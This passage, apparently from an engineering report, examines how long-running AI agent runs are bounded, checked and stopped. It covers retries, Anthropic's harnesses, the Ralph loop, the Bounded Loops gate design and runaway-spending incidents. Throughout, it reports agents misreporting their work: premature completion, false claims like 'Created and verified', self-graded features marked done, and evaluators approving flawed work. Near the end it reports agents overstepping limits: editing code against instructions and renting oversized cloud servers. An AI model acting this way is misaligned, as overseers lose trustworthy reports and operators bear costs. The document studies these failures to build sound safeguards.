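| Heartbeat timeout | Off | Gives up on an attempt that stops sending signals |
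| Time limit for the workflow | Unlimited | Ends the whole run |

Temporal rejects an activity unless the developer sets at least one of the two attempt limits. With the other defaults, the wait between retries starts at one second and doubles each time, up to 100 seconds. An activity that always fails immediately would run about 870 times on the first day and continue at nearly the same rate until someone noticed. Temporal warns that the cost can build up silently if each try is a paid model request. The maximum number of attempts includes the first one, so a limit of three allows two retries.

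When an attempt exceeds its time limit, the server schedules another without stopping the code that is already running. In most of Temporal's programming languages, the worker tries to cancel the old attempt about five seconds later, but this works only if the code responds to the cancellation. Both attempts can therefore run at the same time. If a refund has a limit of ten seconds and the payment company takes twelve, the customer can be refunded twice, for a total of $80, even if nothing crashes.

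Heartbeats are signals that an activity sends to show that it is still running. In long jobs, they let the server detect a crashed worker within, say, a minute instead of waiting hours for the attempt's time limit. A heartbeat can also carry a progress note, such as the last file processed, so the next attempt can continue from there. When someone cancels a run, the activity receives the cancellation only through its next heartbeat, so an activity that sends no heartbeats never receives it.

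None of the limits on activities will stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. If it keeps reading the same file and getting valid replies from the model, every activity succeeds and the history keeps growing. Stopping it requires a step limit in the workflow code or a time limit on the whole workflow. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Infinite retries handling*, when the workflow time limit expires, the server closes the run without giving the code a chance to react, and activities already in progress continue until they send a heartbeat or finish. The reply suggests putting a timer inside the workflow instead, which gives the code time to clean up.

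### Compensating actions

If a run fails partway through, some of its completed actions may need reversing. A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Temporal's *Saga Pattern* gives the example of a program that opens a customer account by adding an address, then a client record, then a bank account. If the last step fails, the program disconnects the bank account, removes the client record and clears the address, in that order.

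Temporal recommends registering each compensating action before running the step it would reverse, so that the step can still be undone if it takes effect but the worker crashes before reporting it. This means the compensating action may also run when the step never took effect. If the agent in the refund example registered a $40 charge as compensation and the refund never went through, the charge would take $40 from a customer who had received nothing. The compensating action must therefore check whether there is anything to reverse. It must also be idempotent, because the platform may retry it.

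According to Temporal's manual, some operations have no meaningful compensation. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it cannot make the recipient forget the first message. Compensation also takes time, during which other people and programs can see the half-finished state. For these reasons, Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. If the order of steps allows, an agent can reduce the problem by leaving irreversible actions until the others have succeeded.

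How a run is stopped determines whether compensation happens. According to a summary in Temporal's *Activities*, termination is a hard stop, while cancellation is a request for the workflow to run its cleanup code. Cancellation can therefore serve as a controlled stop, but it may take a long time because Temporal advises developers to let compensating actions retry until they succeed.

### Resuming work that should have ended

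Crash recovery can also resume a run that somebody wanted to stop. Killing Joshi's Crewroom ended the command it was running too, but killing a Temporal worker does not end the run. The server treats the killed worker as crashed and gives its work to another worker, so a person has to cancel or terminate the run through the server to end it.

A resumed run may also act on outdated information. Suppose the payment system is down for two days, and the shop's staff give the customer $40 in cash. When the system comes back, the agent continues from its history and sends another $40. An idempotency key does not prevent this, because the payment company has no record of the cash. The workflow would have to check whether the customer is still owed the refund before sending it.

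Temporal sets no age limit by default. It once had a ten-year limit but removed it, according to the same forum reply. Cloudflare passes the recovery function the start time of the interrupted work, and suggests that a chat agent might not continue a reply more than a few minutes old. If the recovery function keeps failing, Cloudflare stops retrying it after 24 hours by default.

Cloudflare also lets developers cancel certain background jobs. It records a cancelled job as aborted and won't resume it after a restart. But code that is already running stops only if it checks for the cancellation, so a job can keep running after Cloudflare has recorded it as aborted.

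## Work spread over many sessions: Anthropic's harnesses for long-running agents

An agent can lose its place even without a crash, because a big job fills the context window and the next session starts with no memory of the last one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and know nothing about the previous shift. In 2026, Anthropic published further posts describing harnesses for newer models that could work without parts of the 2025 design.

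### Running out of room and stopping too early

The 2025 post gives the example of an agent told to "build a clone of claude.ai", Anthropic's chat website. Given only a short request like that, Claude Opus 4.5 did not produce a professional-quality app, even when a harness ran it through several context windows and compacted the conversation.

The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent found unfinished code with no notes, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Compaction didn't fix this, because the summaries were not always clear enough to work from.

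Another failure came later in the project, when the agent in a new session looked at the code, saw that much of it already worked, and declared the job done. This is usually called *premature completion*. A harness that ends the run at the first reply without a tool call does nothing to prevent it.

### A list of everything that doesn't work yet

In Anthropic's harness, the first session, called the *initialiser*, has its own prompt and prepares the project for later sessions. It writes a progress file for notes and a script that starts the app. It also saves a first version of the code in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions so that anyone can go back to them.

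The initialiser then expands the user's request into a list of features. For the chat website, the list had more than 200 entries. One entry is "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", followed by five steps for checking it and a "passes" field, which starts as false for every feature.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic engineers, set out what each later session does:

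1. It reads the progress file.
2. It runs the start-up script and a quick test to make sure the app still works.
3. It picks one feature that does not yet pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it saves the code in Git and changes "passes" to true.
6. If any features remain, the harness starts a new session.

Each session must also leave the code tidy enough for a developer to start on the next feature without cleaning up first. A session that handles one feature is less likely to fill its context window, and if it does, the next session can return to the last saved version. An agent about to declare the project finished too early will find, say, 140 entries still marked false.

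### What counts as the run

In this design, a run starts with the user's request and ends when no entry in the feature list is marked false. At one feature per session, 200 features need at least 200 sessions. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) puts the work on Anthropic's C compiler at roughly 2,000 sessions.

A limit on each session therefore does not usefully limit the whole run. With a cap of 100 steps per session, 200 sessions could take 20,000 steps. To limit the total, the harness has to carry a count from one session to the next.

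Short sessions save tokens. In the earlier example, a single session of 100 steps sends 10.4 million input tokens. Four sessions of 30 steps, each including five steps to reread the notes, send about 4.1 million in total.

The session that builds a feature also marks it as passing on the list, so the agent still judges its own work. But it now makes 200 small claims, each with steps for checking it, instead of one large claim. Anthropic's later example code is stricter. According to SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents*, the code treats a task as failed until there is observable evidence of success, and a separate agent reviews the work in a fresh context window.

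A feature that passed once may also break later. *LoopsBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, found that the agents' later work broke several per cent of the requirements they had already met. The agents also wrote far fewer tests than the projects' own test suites contain, so they had few ways to detect the breakage. A run can therefore end with 200 entries marked true even though some of those features are broken, unless the harness checks the whole list again at the end.

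Anthropic demonstrated the design only on web apps. VentureBeat reported that the company also left open whether one general coding agent or several specialised ones would work better.

### A separate agent to judge the work

Anthropic then tried dividing the work among several agents. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, found that agents asked to assess their own work praised it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Making a separate agent strict proved much easier than making the builder self-critical. The resulting harness has three agents:

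- **The planner** expands a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product. It leaves the technical details open, because an early mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
- **The generator** builds the app one feature at a time, in stretches of work called *sprints*.
- **The evaluator** opens the running app in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades the sprint.

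Before each sprint, the generator proposes what to build and how to test it, and the generator and the evaluator revise the proposal until they agree. They record the result, the *sprint contract*, in a file before the generator writes any code. The contract for one level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a sprint that falls below the minimum on any of these goes back to the generator with comments for another attempt.

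Rajasekaran gave this harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. During the run, the evaluator caught faults such as a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of the area it should have filled.

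The comparison rests on one run of each. The harness run cost 22 times as much, and Rajasekaran did not give the single agent another $191 to find and fix its own faults. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the separate evaluator, the planner and the additional work.

In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but then reasoned that they did not matter and approved the work. Approving work that does not meet the requirement is called a *false accept*. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments a person would have made differently, and rewrote its instructions. The evaluator still missed bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly. Prabaker and Wilson add that the team tried showing the evaluator the generator's reasoning but preferred a short handover, because the evaluator can adopt the generator's mistaken confidence.

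Even with a good evaluator, it may be unclear when to stop. In an experiment with web page designs, the generator and evaluator went through 5 to 15 rounds per page, taking up to four hours. Scores rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version over the last one, so a harness that keeps only the newest version can lose the best one. For a Dutch art museum, the first nine rounds led to a polished, conventional page. In the tenth, the generator discarded that page and built a 3D gallery with paintings on the walls. A cap of nine rounds would have ended the run before the gallery was built.

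### "Context anxiety" and rules that go out of date

Some stopping problems are specific to particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, which Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction was not enough to prevent this, because it continues the same conversation in a shorter form. The engineers therefore used a *context reset*, in which the harness clears the window and starts a new agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets take extra time and tokens, and the new agent has only the information in the file and the project.

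Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with compaction. A later Anthropic post, *Scaling Managed Agents*, calls the resets "dead weight" on that model. But Prabaker and Wilson say the habit was still present in Opus 4.5 and gone in Opus 4.6. None of these accounts gives a measurement, so it is unclear how strong the habit was in either model.

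With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints as well, and the evaluator checked the app only after each full round of building. A request for a music production program in the browser led to this run:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
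| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The three checks made up about 8% of the cost. The first found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button did not record anything. Rajasekaran does not report the third's result. The evaluator could operate the controls but could not hear the music, which the engineers thought was poor. The total is well below the $200 for the game maker, but the app, the model and the harness all differ, so the difference does not show that the simpler harness is cheaper.

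Rajasekaran explains these changes by arguing that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone. A context reset is meant for a model that gives up near its context limit. A rule that sends the agent back to work whenever it claims to be done is meant for a model that stops too soon. Once the model no longer has the weakness, the reset or rule wastes money and may do harm.

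Some agents have the opposite problem and stop too late. *Termination Lag* (2026) tested five models on three coding benchmarks. In the main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in each solved run came after the code was first correct. The agents spent most of those steps checking and exploring, and later edits sometimes broke the fix. Some checking is sensible, since an agent can't be sure its first fix is right. But a rule that forces an agent to continue when it already stops too late could waste more steps and break more fixes.

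To find out which rules were obsolete, Rajasekaran first cut the harness back drastically, but could not match the earlier results or tell which parts had mattered. The next attempt removed one part at a time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* likewise advises developers to ask what they can stop doing as models improve. That advice suits rules that make up for a model's weakness. Spending caps and stop buttons instead limit the damage when something unexpected goes wrong, and a more capable model may be able to do more damage.

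### A record outside the harness

If developers keep changing the harness, a long run needs a record that does not depend on it. Anthropic describes a hosted service that separates the harness from the *sandbox*, where the agent's code runs, and from a log of everything that has happened. Anthropic calls this log a "session", but it can cover many context windows, so it is closer to a record of a whole run.

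At first, all of these shared one *container*, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the log disappeared with it. Engineers also couldn't tell a bug in the harness from a lost message or a failed container, because all three looked the same from outside.

In the new design, the harness writes events to the separate log as it works. If the harness crashes, another one continues from the log, much as on a durable execution platform. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports the tool call to the model as an error, and the model can try again in a new sandbox. The log also makes compaction less risky, because the harness can look up details that a summary left out.

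Anthropic also moved passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox's reach. An attacker who tricked the agent into revealing them could have started new, unrestricted sessions, which a limit on the original run would not have stopped.

### The Ralph loop

A harness for long jobs can also be a single line. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, a post from July 2025, presents a technique named after a character in *The Simpsons*:

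```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

This command sends a file of instructions to Claude Code, waits for the session to end, then starts a new session with the same file, and repeats this indefinitely. Huntley instructs each session to do one thing from a to-do list, and the project's files preserve the work between sessions. An agent that declares the job done too early does little harm, because it ends only its own session and the next one checks the work against the requirements again.

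The loop has no stopping rule, so a person must decide when to end it. Huntley watches the to-do list closely, and often throws it out and has the agent write a new one. Some mornings the code no longer compiles, and Huntley must choose between restoring an earlier version and writing new prompts to fix the current one.

Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls Huntley's description of "overbaking", in which a loop that runs too long adds strange features, such as encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Dex once used a loop to tidy up a code base. When Dex checked on it after six hours, it had reported the work as finished but was still running, so Dex stopped it by hand.

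Anthropic later released a Ralph plugin for Claude Code with two ways to end the loop. In Mishra-Sharma's example, the user asks the agent to keep working until a physics program is accurate to 0.1%, and the loop ends when the agent writes "DONE" or after 20 rounds. If the agent tries to stop earlier, the plugin sends it back to work. This counters what Mishra-Sharma calls "agentic laziness", in which a model finds an excuse to stop, such as the late hour.

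"DONE" is still only the agent's claim. For a while in Mishra-Sharma's project, Claude tested the physics program at only one setting of its parameters. A claim of success based on those tests would have been wrong, because even the final version was not accurate enough in some cases.

The plugin also keeps the work in one session and compacts it. Dex objects that this misses the purpose of the technique, which is to give each small piece of work a fresh context window. The plugin was hard to switch off, too, because deleting its state file would break Claude Code in that project until the user disabled the whole plugin.

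*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on designing such loops, recommends named end states, a budget ceiling, a detector for lack of progress, and human approval of anything irreversible. The paper reports no experiments, and a test of the Ralph loop shows that a progress detector is hard to set.

### The Zenith comparison

The developers of Zenith, another harness for long jobs, compared it with four simpler designs on eight tasks. The tasks included building a browser game, reproducing research papers and rewriting Git in another programming language. They ran each design with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

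| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| One session | One agent works until it decides that it is done |
| Ralph | Each new session looks for gaps between the work and the original request |
| Plan-Ralph | Sessions tick off a list written at the start, an idea taken from Anthropic's 2025 post |
| Milestone-Ralph | Sessions plan each stage when it begins, and a separate tester must approve it |
| Zenith | A model directs the workers and testers, changes the plan, and decides when to stop |

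Ralph did better than one session on all eight tasks. Zenith had the best average rank and cost less than half as much per task as Ralph. Zenith produced the best single result on five tasks and Ralph on the other three.

Plan-Ralph did worse than plain Ralph on every task from an outside benchmark. The developers say this happened because the list fixed early assumptions in place and agents marked unfinished items as done. Milestone-Ralph recovered most of the loss, which the developers credit to its separate tester. But Milestone-Ralph also changed when the planning happened, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Plan-Ralph was the Zenith team's adaptation of Anthropic's harness, so its worse results are only indirect evidence against the original.

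On the Git task, Ralph's score rose from 0.16 after the first round to 0.27 after the thirty-sixth, with flat stretches, setbacks and sudden jumps. A detector that ended the run after a few rounds without progress might have stopped it just before a jump. Zenith has a language model decide when to stop, so its stopping rule may need to change when the model changes.

The developers tested their own product, and two of the eight tasks were their own. Average ranks also don't show how much better one design was than another. The comparison between Ralph and a single session is the most convincing, because the result held on every task and did not favour the developers' product. The cost advantage over Ralph is harder to interpret because Ralph never stops by itself, so its cost depended on the number of rounds or the time limit the developers chose. Stopping Ralph earlier would have made it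 cheaper but lost some of its later gains.

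## Who decides that the work is done: the Bounded Loops proposal

Anthropic's 2025 harness let the agent that built a feature mark it as passing, and Zenith had a language model decide when to stop. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) propose a harness that ignores the agent's opinion of its own work. A gate determines whether the work is done, and limits set in advance determine when to give up. They prove that such a run must end and calculate the maximum number of attempts. They also measure how often their own checks approve bad work.

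The Bounded Loops proposal contrasts this with an open-source harness that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026. Its developers describe completion in the documentation as "worker self-declaration" and leave an independent evaluator for later. The harness checks who may declare the work finished, but it doesn't check the work itself.

### A worker, a gate and a budget

A *bounded loop* consists of a worker (usually an agent), a gate, and a budget that limits attempts and resources such as time and tokens. The harness runs the worker and then the gate, repeating until the work passes the gate or the budget runs out.

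The gate must be separate from the worker, must not receive the worker's account of what it did, and must be impossible for the worker to change. Many teams keep a test script in the same folder as the work. That meets only the first condition, because an agent that fails the test can edit it.

To prevent this, the person who writes the loop lists the files that the worker may not touch, such as the gate's code and its reference data. After each attempt, the harness checks those files and ends the run if any have changed. It also checks for new configuration files that change which tests run, since the worker could use one to skip a failing test without editing it.

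Most of the gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote are small programs that check one thing. For example, they turned "the prose is readable" into a limit of 25 words on the average sentence. Such a program always gives the same result for the same text, but a text can have short sentences and still be unreadable. Where a program isn't enough, they allow a language model as a second gate, as long as both gates must approve. The model may then reject more good work, but it can't let through anything the program would have stopped, a safeguard that Anthropic's evaluator agents lacked.

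### Five outcomes

Every loop ends in one of five states.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Done | The gate approved the work |
| Halt | The budget ran out, or the worker stopped making progress, before the gate approved anything |
| Pause | The run is waiting for a person's approval |
| Killed | Someone used the kill switch, or the worker changed a protected file |
| Error | The gate could not reach a verdict |

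After a halt, someone should look at the task or the work and perhaps allow more attempts. After an error, someone has to repair the gate, because more attempts would only waste money.

Faulty work and a faulty gate can produce the same error message. Suppose a gate fails because it can't read a data file. If the worker wrote the file, the work is wrong, and the worker should get the error message and another attempt. If the file is the gate's own reference data, nothing the worker does can help. The harness uses the list of protected files to decide which case it is.

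Bhardwaj and colleagues got this wrong at first. When the worker's file was empty or malformed, 24 of their gate programs reported that they could not check the work, which ended runs that another attempt might have saved. The mistake also caused 84 of 233 test cases to be counted as "not judged" and left out of the gates' error rate, which looked perfect without these hard cases.

A halt can also be misleading. In one run, the harness withheld a setting that the agent program needed, so the program exited each time without doing anything. The loop used up its attempts and halted, and the record showed four failed attempts even though the agent had never attempted the task. In another test, one company's agent halted on every task while three others succeeded at the first try. The harness had not given it permission to write files, and when it did write one, it used a different folder and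 reported "Created and verified". The gate was right to reject the unchanged work, but a published comparison would have attributed the harness's fault to the agent.

The harness records each attempt and its verdict in a log that outsiders can check. Each entry contains a *hash* of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone later edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The hashes don't protect the last entry, which holds the final verdict, and someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all of them. Detecting that requires a copy of the latest hash, kept where that person can't change it.

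### When finished work can reopen

Most large jobs consist of several stages, each with its own worker, gate and budget. Bhardwaj and colleagues build on Graph Harness, a design that Hu (2026) proposed in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* but has not yet built or tested. Hu surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 used a plain loop, in which the model picks each action based on the conversation so far. Hu calls the choice of projects subjective, so the figure is a rough guide.

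In Graph Harness, a planner first writes a fixed plan that states which stages depend on which, with no circles. Each stage v has a time limit τ_v and may be retried b_v times. Once a stage has succeeded or finally failed, its state never changes. Leaving aside time spent waiting for people, which has its own limit, the plan must therefore end within

Σ τ_v × (b_v + 1)

Suppose an agent reads figures from invoices, puts them in a table and writes a report. If the stages are allowed up to 3, 4 and 5 attempts respectively, the whole plan can take at most 12 attempts.

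Suppose the report's gate finds a total that can't be right, because the first stage misread an invoice. Hu's rules don't let anyone reopen a finished stage, so the harness would have to try smaller remedies and then write a new plan. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead allow a *repair*, which reopens the earlier stage and everything that depends on it. The reopened stages get their full attempt limits back, since a stage with no attempts left could not fix anything.

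If repair limits are restored, the run may never end. Suppose each stage is allowed two repairs, and its allowance refills whenever it reopens. When stage P fails and reopens stage Q, P uses one repair and Q's allowance refills. When Q then fails and reopens P, P's allowance refills. The two stages can keep reopening each other forever without either exceeding its limit.

The remedy is a single repair budget, R, which covers the whole run and never refills. The run then consists of one first pass and at most R further passes. If stage v may take m_v attempts in each pass, then

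total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

With limits of 3, 4 and 5 and R = 2, the run can take at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. Separate allowances that never refilled would also end the run, but the number of passes would then depend on their sum.

Anyone can work out this figure before the run starts, but the actual number is usually lower because a repair reopens only some of the stages. The harness counts past repairs from its log, so a crash doesn't reset the count. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed that safeguard to see whether their tests would detect the change, the test run never finished.

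The bound limits the number of attempts, but a single attempt by an agent may include hundreds of model requests. It assumes that every attempt and every check eventually ends, so the harness also needs time limits. It also assumes that the worker can change only the files in its own folder. If the reopened stage had paid a refund, the repair could pay it again, unless the payment was idempotent. Hu's design deals with this by giving stages that write, delete or send things fewer retries than stages that only read.

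A further limit ends a loop early if several attempts in a row change nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it with a scripted worker that stopped making changes at a chosen point. With a limit of ten attempts and a window of three, the loop always stopped after exactly three idle attempts, which saved three to seven attempts. An agent that keeps making pointless edits would not trigger this limit. An earlier version compared the files with a copy from the start of the run, so after one early change, every later attempt counted as productive and the limit could fail to trigger.

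### How retries weaken a gate

A gate that sometimes approves bad work gets more chances to do so with every attempt. If it wrongly approves a fraction α of bad attempts, and its mistakes are independent, then the probability that at least one of m bad attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^m

If a gate has a 5% false-accept rate and a worker makes five bad attempts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Repairs allow more attempts. With R = 2, the same stage could make up to 15, and if all of them are bad, the probability rises to 54%.

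The share of approved work that is bad also depends on the worker. Suppose the gate approves all good work and 5% of bad work. If the worker gets half its attempts right, about 5% of the approved work is bad. If it gets only one attempt in ten right, the gate approves good work in 10% of attempts and bad work in 4.5%, so 31% of the approved work is bad. The gate's approvals are therefore much less reliable on tasks the agent usually fails.

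Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A gate that is a fixed program gives the same verdict on the same file, so resubmitting identical bad work gains nothing. But an agent that reads the reasons for each rejection may learn what the gate checks, and bad work could then pass more easily on later attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues have not yet measured whether this happens.

Hu's formula for the quality of a finished plan multiplies together the reliability of the check at each stage, so ten stages with 95% reliable checks give about a 60% chance that everything is correct. The formula leaves out retries, so it gives the same answer whether each stage had one attempt or ten. Two reports of success can therefore look alike even though one agent had far more chances to get bad work past a check.

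### Checks that approve nothing at all

Some gates approve bad work because of how they are built. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two such defects.

The first is *vacuity*, in which a missing file or an empty list satisfies the check. In one of the paper's loops, the worker had to correct a set of accounts, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so a worker could pass by deleting all the transactions. The instructions prohibited this, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

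A less obvious case involved a gate meant to catch invented legal citations. The gate looked up every citation that matched a search pattern built from a list of known law reports, so it missed any citation to a report not on the list. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it a document citing the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", it found no citations to check and approved the document.

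Checking first that the items exist prevents a gate from passing merely because they are missing. The accounts gate now keeps a list of the original transactions and rejects the work if any has disappeared.

The second defect is *self-attestation*, in which the thing being checked supplies the answer. A gate would have this defect if it relied on the "passes" field in Anthropic's 2025 feature list, because the agent fills in that field. To avoid the defect, the gate would have to test the feature, since checking that the field exists would not help.

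Bhardwaj and colleagues found three cases in their own software. In one, the harness was supposed to record which gate had given each verdict, but it took the name from the gate itself, and that name could have been false. In another, their installer failed but its test passed, because the test used a stand-in for the user's computer that accepted every installation, when many real computers would have refused.

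### What the measurements found

Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated their gates with *mutation testing*, a method from software engineering. They took work that a gate had approved, damaged it, and ran the gate again to count false accepts. They also made harmless changes to see whether the gates rejected good work.

The Bounded Loops catalogue contains 69 loops, each a small task with a planted fault, from fields such as finance, law and software. The main measurements cover 57 of them. That leaves out twelve, but the paper lists only eleven exclusions, mostly loops that need software the package doesn't include. The paper's counts by gate type also add up to 68 rather than 69. One loop seems to be unaccounted for, which makes little difference to the results.

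All the gates had passed review and were already in released software. The tests found 47 defects in them:

- 20 cases in which a gate approved damaged work
- 14 in which it still did so after a partial fix
- 11 in which it reported that it could not check work that it should have rejected
- 2 in which it rejected good work

Since some of these are repeat failures after a fix, 47 defects need not mean 47 different gates.

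Bounded Loops reports that the repaired gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work and rejected none of 62 harmless changes. Simple programs made 171 of the damaged pieces by emptying a file or replacing its contents with blanks or filler. Five coding agents made the other 38. The agents saw the purpose of each task but not the gate, and their job was to meet the letter of the requirement while defeating its point. One kept a contract clause's heading but reversed the obligation beneath it, and another renamed a "password" field "passwd" to get past a search for exposed passwords.

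The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same tests had guided the repairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore tested the unchanged gates on a new kind of damage that removed a file's content but kept its structure, leaving, for example, a document with all its headings and no text. The gates approved 21 of 67 such files. Seven of those approvals were correct. For example, one task was to remove fixed waiting times from some tests, and emptying the tests did remove them. Excluding these seven left 14 false accepts out of 60, or 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 35%.

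Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. Bhardwaj and colleagues had fixed a gate for instruction manuals that approved headings with nothing under them, but they had not fixed three gates for legal documents with the same weakness. A data protection agreement with empty clauses therefore still passed. The original tests could not reveal this because they deleted the headings along with the text under them.

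The figures of zero and 23.3% each depend on the kind of damage tested, and real agents make other mistakes, so neither predicts how often these gates would approve a real agent's bad work. Comparing the two is more useful, since it shows that a gate can pass every test its makers have thought of and still fail often on another kind of damage.

The team also chose the tasks, wrote the gates and designed most of the damage, and its lead author founded the company that develops the software. To limit bias, the team released its code and barred the programs that damage the files from reading the gates. These measures can't reveal a weakness that nobody on the team imagined. The team had two commercial coding agents review the harness, and they found the three cases of self-attestation. The earlier tests could not have found them, because those tests damage only the worker's files and the faults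 were in the harness. One of the agents also edited the code, despite instructions not to change it.

A related problem is that the same model may write both the work and the gate. The worker can't edit the gate, but the work and the gate may still miss the same case. In a companion study of two copies of one model working in sequence, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that both copies failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. That study did not involve gates, so it only suggests how closely a model's errors might match those in a gate it wrote.

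### Saving time for a handover

A time limit can waste the work it interrupts. If the agent leaves no notes for the next run, a job too long for one run may never finish.

Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this by reserving part of the time limit for a handover note. If the limit is W seconds and the reserve is r, the agent works for at most W − r seconds and then has up to r seconds to write the note. The reserve must be less than half the limit. For example, a loop with a limit of 960 seconds and a reserve of 60 would stop work after 900 seconds and spend up to a minute on the note. This keeps the stated limit accurate, though adding the minute after the 960 seconds would be simpler.

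The agent also gets time to write a note when it runs out of attempts or stops making progress. It gets none when a person uses the kill switch, because that person wants it to stop immediately. Failing to write the note does not change the recorded outcome.

This stop is only partly controlled. When the working time runs out, the harness shuts down the agent's program whatever it is doing, which can leave a file half edited. The note may explain what happened, but it doesn't restore the file. The note is also the agent's own account of the work, and no gate checks it.

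The time limit W doesn't cover the gate. The harness never interrupts a check, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. In the released software, each check may take as long as W, so a run with a limit of 16 minutes could last 32.

For a while, the harness checked the time limit only between attempts. A loop with a limit of 120 seconds once ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it. The limits were also unrealistically short. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, while real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker needed less than half a second. The new limits allow 90 seconds per attempt plus the reserve. For every limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

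### Microsoft's harness

Microsoft's Agent Framework offers some of the same controls. Microsoft (2026) released its harness component on 22 July, with a configurable limit on how many times the agent can run its tool-calling loop. InfoQ (2026) reports a test by the Microsoft architect Aqib Sherwani in which the framework stopped its own loop after 40 round trips and returned a result with a notice that it had reached the limit.

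Developers can also have the harness restart the agent until a completion condition is met. This feature was off by default at the July release. Because it was not yet ready for general release, Microsoft showed a warning to anyone who turned it on.

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that in Microsoft's harness, the program that judges completion runs in the same software as the agent, so nothing guarantees that the agent can't influence it. The harness's limit on tool calls also covers only one request, whereas their own bound covers every stage and repair. They found no documented ceiling on tokens or time that would stop a run partway. They compared the designs on paper and did not test Microsoft's harness against their own. A developer using Microsoft's harness could get much of the same protection by having the completion condition call a check on a machine the agent can't reach.

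## Runaway spending: three agents without an effective ceiling

A cap on attempts does not limit the bill, because one attempt can include hundreds of paid requests. In three incidents in 2026, agents ran up bills of about $50,000, $6,531 and $1,000 before a person noticed.

### A corrupted value in a ledger

A global financial services company assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases. When the agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (the marker for an empty field), the formatting tool it called failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

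The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells it from a news report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). The average call cost about $3.33, which is a lot for a model request, since Alderson's 100-step session with Claude Opus 5 averaged 21 cents a step. The agent may have sent very long requests or paid for other services, but Churchill does not explain what the calls were.

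Churchill argues that the harness should have checked a spending ceiling before every paid call. With a $50 ceiling and one call at a time, the run would have ended after about 15 calls. The run would have cost even less under a rule that sent the problem to a person as soon as the formatting tool failed. Churchill also writes that adversarial testing would not have found the fault, since nobody attacked the agent. But an ordinary test with a corrupted record might have found it, much as Joshi's injected faults exposed errors in Crewroom.

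A ceiling would not have protected the accounts, because an agent can make 15 wrong changes to a database in 15 calls. To protect them, Churchill recommends that the agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would apply.

### Oversized servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the technology behind the internet's main connections. On 9 May 2026, an agent with the username JertLinc3522 asked the administrators to help it join so that it could index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) quotes its first message, in which the agent wrote that its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories and that its user's Amazon Web Services (AWS) key would expire the following week. Despite these limits, it could still rent servers.

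*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. Cross estimates that one server at $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. When the setup hit errors, the agent deployed the same template again, and each try created more servers and load balancers (which spread traffic between servers). Cross attributes most of the bill to these duplicates.

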